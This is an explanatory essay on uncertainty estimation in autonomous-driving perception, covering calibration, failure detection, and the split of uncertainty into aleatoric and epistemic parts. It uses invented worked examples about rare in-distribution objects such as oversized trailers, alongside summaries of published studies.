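# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Autonomous Driving, and Why Rare Events Inside the Training Distribution Are Hard to Flag

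## What a driving network predicts and how its confidence is checked

An autonomous car interprets traffic largely with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers tune the weights on recorded examples until the outputs come close to the recorded answers. Every output is an estimate, and researchers who study uncertainty in driving look for ways to identify unreliable estimates while the car is moving. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the sensor data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. Events that appear only rarely in the training data are hard to flag using either kind of uncertainty.

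Suppose a car approaches a junction while an oversized flatbed trailer turns across its path. Such trailers appear ten times among the hundred thousand vehicles in the car's training data. The network draws a box around the cab and labels it a truck eight metres long, with a confidence of 90%. The trailer is 25 metres long, and most of it lies outside the box.

The weakness in this invented scene also appears in tests on real driving data. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, ranked the objects in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, by how unusual they were. Among the rarest were trucks, flatbed trailers, a motorcycle underneath a trailer and a few boxes that human labellers had got wrong. Vehicles between three and seven metres long made up 96.18% of the total.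 On these, a detector trained with every available label reached an average precision of 0.900 (the measure runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed objects and false detections). On longer vehicles it reached 0.602. Length is only a stand-in for rarity, since an ordinary bus also exceeds seven metres. The score over all vehicles was 0.895, which does not show the gap between the two groups.

### From sensor data to a plan

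Driving software usually works in stages. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, lists them as sensing, perception, planning and control. The perception stage turns camera images, radar returns and lidar points (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene. For each object, it typically includes a class, a box with a position and size, and a confidence score.

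Motion prediction then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. The same past motion can lead to different futures. For example, a vehicle in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) explains that a prediction model therefore has to output several possible trajectories, each with a probability. The planner uses these predictions to discard paths that could end in a collision and choose a safe one, and the controller converts the chosen path into steering and braking.

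Errors in detection carry through to prediction and planning. If the box around the trailer ends at the cab, the prediction stage forecasts the path of an eight-metre object through the junction, and the planner treats the space behind it as free road. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, gives the example of the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. According to his account of Tesla's statement, the vision system mistook the white side of a turning trailer for bright sky.

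An end-to-end planner combines the stages in one trained system that takes in sensor data and a route and outputs a driving plan. Abdel Madjid and colleagues contrast Waymo's modular design, in which engineers can test each component separately, with Tesla's end-to-end model. The two designs are less distinct than their names suggest. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems keep detected objects, maps or occupied space as intermediate outputs, which engineers can inspect when the plan looks odd. A steering command alone reveals little about the planner's uncertainty, but a planner that outputs several candidate paths with probabilities can at least show that waiting and proceeding are both plausible.

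### Training on an average

Whatever the output, training follows much the same recipe. A loss function measures how far each output lies from the recorded answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss over all N training examples small:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big)$$

Here x is the input, y the recorded answer and f the network. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right class. For an end-to-end planner, the recorded answer is often the path a human driver took, and the loss grows with the planned path's distance from it. Guan and colleagues object that a logged path is one driver's choice under one set of circumstances. A planner that must output a single path may then learn a compromise between waiting and going that no driver would choose.

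The formula has no term for how dangerous a mistake is. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), safety engineers at Bosch, stress that standard losses weight every example equally, although calling a person "road" is far worse than calling a bus a truck. Frequent cases influence training more because they supply more examples, but severity has no effect unless developers add weights or repeat the critical examples.

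If ten of 100,000 vehicles are trailers and the network gives the right class a probability of just 1% on all ten, each trailer has a high loss of 4.6, but together they add only 0.00046 to the average. Raising the probability of the right class on all the other vehicles from 95.00% to 95.05% lowers the average by slightly more than that. A large network can often fit both groups, so it need not sacrifice one for the other, but training on the average loss does very little to prioritize the trailers.

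### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score z for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 4 for "truck", 1 for "car" and 0 for "cyclist" become probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The network predicts "truck", and its confidence is the probability of that class, about 94%.

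A softmax value has the form of a probability, but the formula does not tie it to how often the network is right. It only compares the classes on a fixed list, so the values add up to one even if the object belongs to none of them. For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading a softmax value as the probability that the answer is correct. The trailer has a different problem, since "truck" is on the list and may even be the right label. The network got the object's extent wrong, which the class probabilities do not measure.

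Lengths, distances and future positions are regression outputs, meaning numbers on a continuous scale. Here a network can produce two values, an estimate μ and a variance σ², which describes how widely the true value is likely to scatter around the estimate. If engineers assume that the errors follow a bell curve, the loss for one example is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

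The first term is large when the error is large and the variance is small. The second term grows with the variance, so the network cannot keep the loss low by predicting a large variance for every input. For an error of ten metres, the loss is about 199 if σ is half a metre and 2.8 if σ is ten metres. For an error of half a metre, the smaller σ gives the lower loss. Over many examples, training pushes the predicted variance towards the typical squared error for similar inputs.

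A network trained this way can predict noise that recurs in its data, such as the scatter in distance estimates for far-off cars. But the same weights produce both the variance and the estimate, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a network's uncertainty output is open to the same generalisation errors as any other output. For the trailer, the network could output eight metres with a σ of either half a metre or ten metres.

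### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a network's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. To check it, an evaluator collects cases with roughly the same confidence and counts the correct ones. Of 1,000 detections at 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of cases with similar confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

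Suppose ten of those 1,000 detections are oversized trailers, and all ten are wrong. If 900 of the other 990 are right, calibration at this confidence is still perfect. Yet accuracy is 90.9% on ordinary vehicles and zero on trailers, though both carry the same 90% confidence. The trailer errors would be hard to notice even if the other 990 were right exactly 90% of the time. The total would then be 891, nine short of the target, but chance alone moves such a count by about nine or ten in either direction, so an evaluator would have no reason to suspect a problem.

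Calibration is a property of the set of cases the evaluator chose to pool. Checking the trailers separately would expose the failure, but someone has to think to do so and then find enough trailers for a reliable estimate.

Good calibration on every known group would not be enough to make confidence a useful warning of errors. Suppose a network labels every object "car" at 90% confidence, on roads where 90% of the objects are cars. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every object, so it cannot distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfident networks, divides all raw scores by one number, which engineers fit on held-out data. Corbière notes that this improves calibration but does not help detect errors, because it leaves the ranking of cases by confidence essentially unchanged.

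All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the training data. A case is in-distribution if it comes from the same mixture of situations as the training data, even if that situation is rare in the mixture. The trailer, with its ten training examples, is in-distribution. Cases from a source that the training data did not cover, such as an unknown object class or a new region, are out-of-distribution. An electric scooter was out-of-distribution for a detector whose training data predated scooters, and Abrecht and colleagues expect such a detector to label the rider a pedestrian. Usage varies. Jiang and colleagues call unusual vehicles "in-category, out-of-distribution" even when those vehicles come from the training set.

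### Failure detection

A car needs to judge each output individually. Failure detection is the task of flagging a model's wrong outputs, whatever caused them. It requires an uncertainty score and a threshold above which the system raises a flag. An uncertainty score is any number computed at run time that is meant to rise when the output is likely to be wrong. The simplest is one minus the confidence, but this can't separate correct from wrong detections among the 1,000 above, because they all have the same confidence. Suppose, then, that engineers have added another score and try it at three thresholds. The counts in this example are invented.

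| Threshold | Wrong outputs flagged (of 100) | Trailers among them (of 10) | Right outputs flagged (of 900) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0 | 9 | 50% | 1% |
| Middle | 80 | 0 | 90 | 80% | 10% |
| Low | 90 | 0 | 270 | 90% | 30% |

The true positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. How many false alarms a car can tolerate is a separate problem. Some authors, including Corbière, treat correct outputs as the positives. The true positive rate is then the share of correct outputs that pass without a flag, which would be 90% at the middle threshold. Readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses.

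To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn right one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the trailers have lower scores than every right output, joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.86.

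That would be a respectable result, even though the score never picks out a trailer. If a better score separated the other 90 errors perfectly from the correct outputs, its AUROC would rise to 0.90 with the trailers still at the bottom of the ranking. AUROC pools all errors, just as calibration pools all cases at one confidence, so a small group of failures can have little effect on either measure.

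Comparisons between models also need care because, as Corbière points out, each model makes its own mistakes, so detecting them is a different problem for each model. A network that errs only on baffling scenes may get a lower AUROC than a worse network with many obvious errors, and still be safer to drive with.

### What a flag can set off

The mildest response to a low-confidence flag is to slow down and gather more sensor data. Guan and colleagues describe a stronger response, where a fallback planner takes over with conservative braking or rule-based lane keeping. Corbière adds that a car could rely more on its other sensors when the camera output is doubtful at night, or sound an alarm and return control to the driver. Returning control requires a driver who has enough time to react.

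Each of these has drawbacks. Guan and colleagues warn that an overly cautious monitor can leave a car frozen or barely moving, and stopping can itself be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 case in which a routing error took a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but the fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck while steering around the Waymo. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No uncertainty score was involved in that stop, but a car that stops because its monitor raised a flag can end up in the same position.

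Storing the data for human labelling carries no such risk, because the work happens after the drive and a false flag wastes only a labeller's time. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of this on recorded scenes. They trained a detector on a tenth of the labelled data, sent the rarest-looking objects in the remainder to human labellers, and used an automatic labeller for the rest. With about 16% of the human labelling, the retrained detector performed as well on both regular and large vehicles as one trained on all the human labels.

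## Inherent noise and model uncertainty: the two definitions

Labelling more oversized trailers is worth paying for only if a network's errors on them come from having seen too few. If the back of a trailer is in darkness, beyond the reach of both headlamps and lidar, the network would have to guess the trailer's length even after training on ten thousand others, so an engineer should pay for a better sensor instead.

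Aleatoric uncertainty is the ambiguity or noise in what the sensors observe, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Such data, or a better model, can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's lack of knowledge. "Aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge". Civil engineers classified risks to structures this way before the terms became common in machine learning. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces their popularity in machine learning to a handful of papers from 2016 and 2017.

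Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat an example about a weather forecaster. She can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50% because it rained on half of the many similar days she has seen. Or she can estimate the chance at 20% from so little data that her estimate might change a lot next month. The 50% chance reflects aleatoric uncertainty, while her uncertainty about the 20% estimate is epistemic.

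Kendall and Gal applied the distinction to road scenes in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They trained a network to label every pixel of street images from CamVid, a public dataset with 367 training images. The network's aleatoric score was high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, where a pixel could belong to either of two things. Where the network failed to mark the footpath in one image, the epistemic score was high but the aleatoric score was not.

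A rare event should raise the epistemic score. If a network has seen ten trailers, many settings of its weights fit those ten about equally well but can give different predictions for the eleventh. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite an account that attributes one car's failure to extremely rare circumstances and stresses epistemic uncertainty for this reason.

### Splitting the total

Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictions of different models vary, so they need more than one set of weights. Bayesian statistics describes which weights are plausible with a posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so researchers approximate it with a small number of models. They can train several networks from different random starts (a deep ensemble), or run one network repeatedly with a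 different random set of units switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). Kendall and Gal used 50 dropout runs per image.

For a number on a continuous scale, such as a length, let there be M models. Model m outputs an estimate μₘ and a variance σₘ², as in the loss function for regression, and μ̄ is the average of the M estimates. The total variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

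The first term is the mean of the models' variances, which is the average noise they predict. The second is the variance of their means, which is zero when all the means are equal. Kendall and Gal used this sum for images. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived its general form from the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017).

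Suppose two of four networks estimate that the trailer is 8 metres away and two estimate 24 metres, each with a σ of half a metre. The average estimate is 16 metres, the aleatoric term is 0.25 square metres and the epistemic term is 64 square metres. If all four instead output 16 metres with a σ of 8 metres, the total variance is almost the same, but all of it is aleatoric.

Classification needs another measure, since "truck" and "car" have no mean. The usual one is entropy, which for a set of class probabilities p is

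$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where k runs over the classes. With a logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain. Write pₘ for the probabilities from model m and p̄ for their average over the models. Depeweg and colleagues split the entropy of the average like this:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

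The last term is the mutual information between the answer y and the choice of model m. It measures how much the entropy of the answer would fall, on average, if we knew which model was right. In practice, a program computes it by subtracting the average entropy from the total entropy.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why an average of entropies counts as noise. Fixing a single model removes the epistemic part, because that model's probabilities don't include uncertainty about the model itself, so any remaining entropy must be aleatoric. Since no one knows which model to fix, the formula averages over all of them. The argument assumes that one of the models is about right.

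### Four models and one pedestrian

Suppose four models look at the same upright shape beside the road, and each outputs a probability that it is a pedestrian.

| Outputs of the four models | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

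The first two rows have the same average and the same total, so a system that kept only the averaged probability could not distinguish them. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases to a group of doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis and a group who are sure of themselves but contradict each other. A planner should slow down in either case, but only the second suggests that labelling more shapes like this one would help.

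Suppose the shape in the third row really is a pedestrian. All four models are wrong by a wide margin, but they agree, so the epistemic part of the total entropy is zero. The aleatoric part is also small. A monitor with a threshold of half a bit of total entropy would flag the other two rows but not this one.

Perfect calibration would not help, since among every hundred objects with an output of 0.02, the two pedestrians would have the same scores as the other 98 objects. Similarly, if four networks all estimate the trailer's length as 8 metres with a σ of half a metre, their epistemic variance is zero, even though the true length of 25 metres is 34 standard deviations away.

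Kendall and Gal claim that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the 2016 Florida crash, in which a Tesla mistook a trailer for sky. That would be true if several plausible models had given different predictions for the trailer (epistemic uncertainty), or if each model's prediction had been uncertain (aleatoric uncertainty). If they had all confidently predicted sky, the tools would have reported low uncertainty of both kinds.

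### What happens to the scores as data grows

Kendall and Gal checked the definitions by changing the amount of training data. They trained depth-estimation networks on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of 400 training photographs with laser-measured distances. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance changed little (0.506, 0.521 and 0.485). When they ran the fully trained network on photographs of indoor rooms, which were not in its training data, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed low at 0.461.

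From this they concluded that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar input and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Their street-scene results support the claim about epistemic uncertainty better than the one about aleatoric uncertainty. When they tested the CamVid-trained network on indoor rooms instead of streets, its epistemic score rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Bickford Smith and colleagues list the claim about aleatoric uncertainty among the misleading ideas that the paper spread.

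All of these figures are averages over every pixel in a test set, so we can learn little from them about a rare object that covers a few hundred pixels. Kendall and Gal point to a single encouraging example, an indoor photograph in which the epistemic score is higher on a person, a rare class in that training set.

Depeweg and colleagues used synthetic data to test how scarcity affects uncertainty scores. They drew 750 points, most of them in three clusters, and added noise whose strength varied from place to place. The epistemic score rose where points were sparse, as the theory predicts, but the total uncertainty did not identify those places. Choosing new training points by the epistemic score then produced a better model than choosing them by total uncertainty.

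Depeweg and colleagues got a different result on their third problem, a simulated system called wet-chicken, in which an agent moves around a square and is returned to the start if it crosses one edge. Data was scarcest in one corner, but the epistemic score peaked in another, next to that edge. The researchers explain that the motion there is harder to learn and so takes more examples. Even in this toy problem, the epistemic score measures how much the plausible models still differ, which depends only loosely on the number of examples. A rare object could therefore get a very low score if all the models misclassify it as something common.

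The result also depended on how they approximated the posterior. One version gave splits close to those of a slow reference method, but two other settings of the same technique did not. Ensembles have a similar problem. Heiss and colleagues point out that training each member on a different random resample of the data makes the members more diverse than training them all on the full set. Batch size, learning rate and other routine settings also affect diversity, and engineers usually choose them without considering that effect. Two teams with the same data can therefore report different amounts of epistemic uncertainty for the same trailer.

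### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a van is parked at the kerb, the camera cannot see behind it, and a pedestrian steps out in a tenth of all recorded scenes like this one. Every model in a well-trained set will output a probability of 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A million more recordings from the same camera would not change that entropy, so the uncertainty meets the definition of aleatoric.

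Then the city mounts a camera on the lamp post across the road, and the car receives its pictures, which show whether a pedestrian is behind the van. The street has not changed, but the pictures remove most of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The car could also have removed much of it by waiting two seconds or creeping forward until it could see past the van.

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a much-cited paper on structural safety, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (its word for aleatoric) if the modeller does not. Under this definition, the label depends on what an engineer intends to work on. The team that trains the camera network would call uncertainty about the pedestrian behind the van aleatory, but the team that decides which sensors to buy would call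 it epistemic, because another sensor might supply the missing information.

Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, extend the argument to systems that gather information as they go, such as a chatbot that can ask its user another question. At any moment, the conversation so far leaves some doubt that no amount of training could remove, so the doubt looks aleatoric. But it also looks epistemic, because one more question might settle it. A car that can creep forward to see more is in much the same position.

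A reasonable reply is that adding a camera changes the input, and different inputs can be expected to have different noise. Heiss and colleagues illustrate this with house sales. A model given only price and floor area cannot predict which houses will sell within a month, and adding the location explains much of what looked like chance. Once the sensors and the moment of the decision are fixed, there is a definite answer to what more training data could achieve. I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it means that "this scene has high aleatoric uncertainty" is an incomplete statement unless the sensors are specified.

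Even with better sensors, a model's design can cause errors. A detector that limits every box to 12 metres will get a 25-metre trailer wrong however many trailers it trains on, while a detector without the limit could get it right. Kirchhof and colleagues describe two views of such errors. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains for the best model of the chosen type after unlimited data, so the error from the 12-metre limit would count as noise. The other, shared by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, holds that choosing a stronger type of model can also reduce uncertainty, so the error would count as epistemic. The second view is more useful for a car because it doesn't treat a correctable design fault as noise.

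### Objections to the formulas

Even when people agree on which uncertainty is reducible, the formulas may not measure it. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) questioned both terms of the entropy split and the idea that they should add up to the total. Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate one of the conflicts with an extreme case. Suppose training has ruled out every model except two, one that gives the pedestrian a probability of 0 and one that gives it 1. The conflict is over whether epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum or close to zero.

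Mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, because the two models disagree completely. Wimmer and colleagues proposed rules under which epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the set of plausible models shrinks, so it would be near zero with only two models left. It would be highest under complete ignorance, where every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. In that state, mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, and the entropy formula counts the remaining 0.72 as noise. A third definition uses distance from the training data, and it gives no value here unless we know how many similar shapes the training set contained.

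For braking, I would side with mutual information, because whether to brake is in serious doubt when the car has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly a pedestrian" and "certainly not." Mutual information is less clearly the right measure for choosing what to label next, because a model with no information about a kind of object has more to learn than 0.28 bits suggests.

The objection to adding the terms is that each depends on the other. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis*, give the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is uncertain and improves with more records. A driving network likewise learns how noisy distance estimates are in heavy snow from the snowy scenes in its training data, and if there are few, its aleatoric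 output is a guess. In the second row of the pedestrian table, the aleatoric part of 0.08 bits implies a nearly unambiguous scene, but it comes from four models, two of which must be badly wrong. Heiss and colleagues advise reading such a pattern simply as high epistemic uncertainty.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object, more basically, that researchers use two words for far more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, the average entropy of the current models' predictions, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data, and these can all differ. The average entropy in the formula only estimates the last of these, and they show that the estimate can be very poor. If four barely trained models all output 0.5 for a pedestrian in a carnival costume, the formula counts the full bit of entropy as aleatoric,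 although training on a few hundred labelled examples of such costumes might bring every output to 0.98.

The third row of the table is worse. Suppose more data moved all four outputs from 0.02 to 0.98. The entropy would be 0.14 bits both before and after, so an epistemic score of zero would have perfectly predicted the change in entropy, even though the original outputs favored the wrong answer. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, and a narrow belief can still be false.

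Their own proposal starts from a decision and the losses its mistakes cause. It defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects, under its own beliefs, after choosing the best available action. If the loss is squared error, this uncertainty is the variance, and if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, it is the entropy. The two decompositions above therefore correspond to different losses, neither of which is closely related to the decision to brake.

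Suppose a needless stop carries a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a loss of 1,000. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.02, driving on has an expected loss of 20 and braking 0.98, so the car should brake. At 0.5, braking is still the better action, with an expected loss of 0.5. Measured by the expected loss of the best action, the shape with the 0.02 is more uncertain than the one with the 0.5, which reverses the order given by entropy. The car would also brake for the 98 in every hundred such shapes that are not pedestrians. The calculation also depends on the probability being accurate. If the four models had output 0.0005, it would have favoured driving on. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an action can be optimal given a set of beliefs even when those beliefs do not match reality.

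Later work has tried to account for the gap between a model's beliefs and reality. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) adds a separate bias term that measures this gap against an outside reference. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that errors shared by all the models never enter the epistemic score. Computing the bias term requires the correct answers, which a car on the road does not have.

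### Do the two scores come apart in practice?

If the formulas separated two different things, some scenes should score high on one and low on the other. In 2017, Kendall and Gal found a hint that the formulas may not separate them cleanly. When they modelled only one kind of uncertainty at a time, the aleatoric and epistemic scores ranked pixels in much the same order, possibly because each compensated for the absence of the other.

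In the largest check, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It tested each method on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On a second dataset of small images in ten classes, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

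The two uncertainties should correlate somewhat, because they can occur together in the world. Fog at night would be a driving example, since it degrades the image and is uncommon in the recordings. Mucsányi and colleagues found that ambiguous photographs were also underrepresented in ImageNet, so a model learns less about them. Using a related decomposition, they estimated that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. When they took two scores from different sources instead of splitting one total, they found a pair with a correlation of just 0.15. The pair was an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how widely the features normally vary.

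The experiments used photographs of single objects and networks trained to convergence on a large dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues caution that models trained on little data may behave differently, and any network has little data on its rare cases. Still, the results came from twelve methods on two datasets, so one bad implementation is unlikely to explain them.

A study of pedestrian tracking seems to reach the opposite result. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 between aleatoric and epistemic scores over 21,324 detections from MOT17, a set of indoor and outdoor videos of people on foot. It uses its own scores instead of either decomposition. The aleatoric score is a Mahalanobis distance, and the epistemic score is a weighted sum of three other measurements on the network's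 features, including how sparsely similar examples surround the new one.

They chose the weights partly to make the correlation small. With equal weights, the average size of the correlation across 24 detector-dataset combinations was 0.23, and tuning reduced it to 0.047. Even 0.23 is far below 0.78, so tuning explains only part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from building the two scores from separate components, which is also how Mucsányi and colleagues got their 0.15.

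The choice of scores is a more awkward problem. Kumar and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance as their aleatoric score, reasoning that blur and occlusion push features away from their usual range. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend the same kind of distance as an epistemic score. In their tests it was the best at spotting corrupted images, though it had an unfair advantage because it was trained on corruptions of the same severity. It had no correlation with how much human annotators disagreed about an image. The setups differ, so both groups could be right about their own data. But a correlation of 0.048 between two scores would be the same if their names were swapped, so we can't use it to tell which score is aleatoric and which is epistemic.

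A low correlation between the two scores also doesn't show that either one measures anything. Random numbers used as an "epistemic score" would have a correlation near zero with every other score. Low correlation is at most a necessary condition for a clean separation, and the ideal value need not be zero, because conditions such as fog at night can raise both kinds of uncertainty. A correlation over 21,324 detections would also hardly change if both scores were low on the ten strangest objects.

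Kumar and colleagues' other evidence includes a correlation of 0.48, on one video, between their aleatoric score and how badly the detected boxes fitted. But badly fitting boxes can come from too little training as well as from blur, so this does not show that the score isolates noise. The epistemic score fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and the largest version of one detector, as expected if a larger model has learned more. Separating the scores was also useful in practice. A system that used both to decide when to switch to a larger detector saved 58% of the computation, compared with 45% for a single combined score. But the epistemic score hardly varied with the quality of the detections, which suggests that it would be a poor warning of errors.

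Validating an uncertainty score requires an independent measure of what the score is meant to estimate. For aleatoric uncertainty, that measure can be how much people disagree when labeling the same image. Mucsányi and colleagues compared scores with this disagreement and found rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all methods. The two datasets they used were the only larger ones they knew of with such labels, and neither comes from driving. For epistemic uncertainty, the natural test is to add training examples of one kind of object and check whether the score falls for that object. Kendall and Gal ran a similar test by training on a quarter, half and all of their data, but they added images without separating them by object and averaged the results over all pixels.

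## Rare, hard, mislabelled and unfamiliar cases told apart

A shortage of training examples is only one reason a detector can appear to fail. Suppose an evaluator counts four errors on one drive.

The detector draws a box around an oversized trailer, but the box ends at the cab. Its training data contained ten such trailers, so this is a rare case, meaning an in-distribution situation with few training examples. More labelled examples of oversized trailers should help.

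It also misses a pedestrian 70 metres away, who returned only four lidar points. This is a hard case because the sensor data does not contain enough information for a sure answer. Four points could just as well come from a signpost, even if the training data includes thousands of distant pedestrians. A denser lidar or driving closer would help.

In the third error, the detector correctly labels a bus "bus", but the evaluator marks the answer as wrong because a human labeller had clicked "car" by accident. Abrecht and colleagues point out that labelling errors like this can make a network look better or worse than it is. They do more harm in training data, because training pushes the network towards the false answer.

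Finally, the detector labels a moose as a cyclist. Its training data contains no moose, and its list of classes has no entry for one. The moose is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, and searching the existing recordings will not find one.

The trailer and the moose involve epistemic uncertainty, and the distant pedestrian involves aleatoric uncertainty. Wrong labels fit neither term well. Random labelling errors act like noise during training, and adding more labels of the same quality would not lower the error rate, but a second labeller could correct the errors. The categories also overlap, since a trailer 150 metres away in fog is both rare and hard.

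### Rare variants of common classes

Some rare cases are easy to find because they have their own label. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of wheelchair users, who are less common in traffic than people on foot. If "wheelchair user" is a class, a developer can count the labels and see the shortage. They also warn of rare variants within a class, which counting labels does not reveal. The oversized trailer is one of many thousands of objects labelled "truck" or "vehicle". A pedestrian in a Halloween costume, an example from Jiang and colleagues, has the same label as other pedestrians.

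Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describe a model of this situation by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations:

$$p(x \mid \text{vehicle}) = \sum_{j} \pi_j \, p_j(x)$$

Here πⱼ is the share of vehicles that belong to subpopulation j, and pⱼ describes how those vehicles appear in the sensor data. The class has a long tail if a few shares are large and most are tiny. One common pattern is Zipf's law, under which the share of the j-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/j.

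Suppose a training set of 100,000 vehicles contains 1,000 subpopulations whose sizes follow Zipf's law. The most common subpopulation would supply about 13,400 vehicles and the least common about 13. A developer who ignored each of the 500 rarest subpopulations as negligible would, in total, ignore about 9% of the vehicles.

Nobody can list the 1,000 subpopulations in advance. Li and colleagues note that these subpopulations need not match any human category and may appear only as fine structure in the features a network has learned. Jiang and colleagues also observe that each rare object is rare in a different way.

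Li and colleagues also criticise Feldman's model, because it assumes that a learning algorithm cannot reliably tell a valid oddity from an error and so memorises both. His measure of memorisation shows why the two are easy to confuse. For a training example with input x and label y, it is

$$\Pr[f(x)=y \text{ when trained with the example}] - \Pr[f(x)=y \text{ when trained without it}]$$

If the data contains a single trailer of an unusual design, the network may classify it correctly only when that trailer is in the training set, which gives a score near 1. If a labeller marks one ordinary bus as a car, the network will label it "car" only when that bus is in the training set, so its score is also near 1. The developer should keep the trailer and correct the bus's label, but can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

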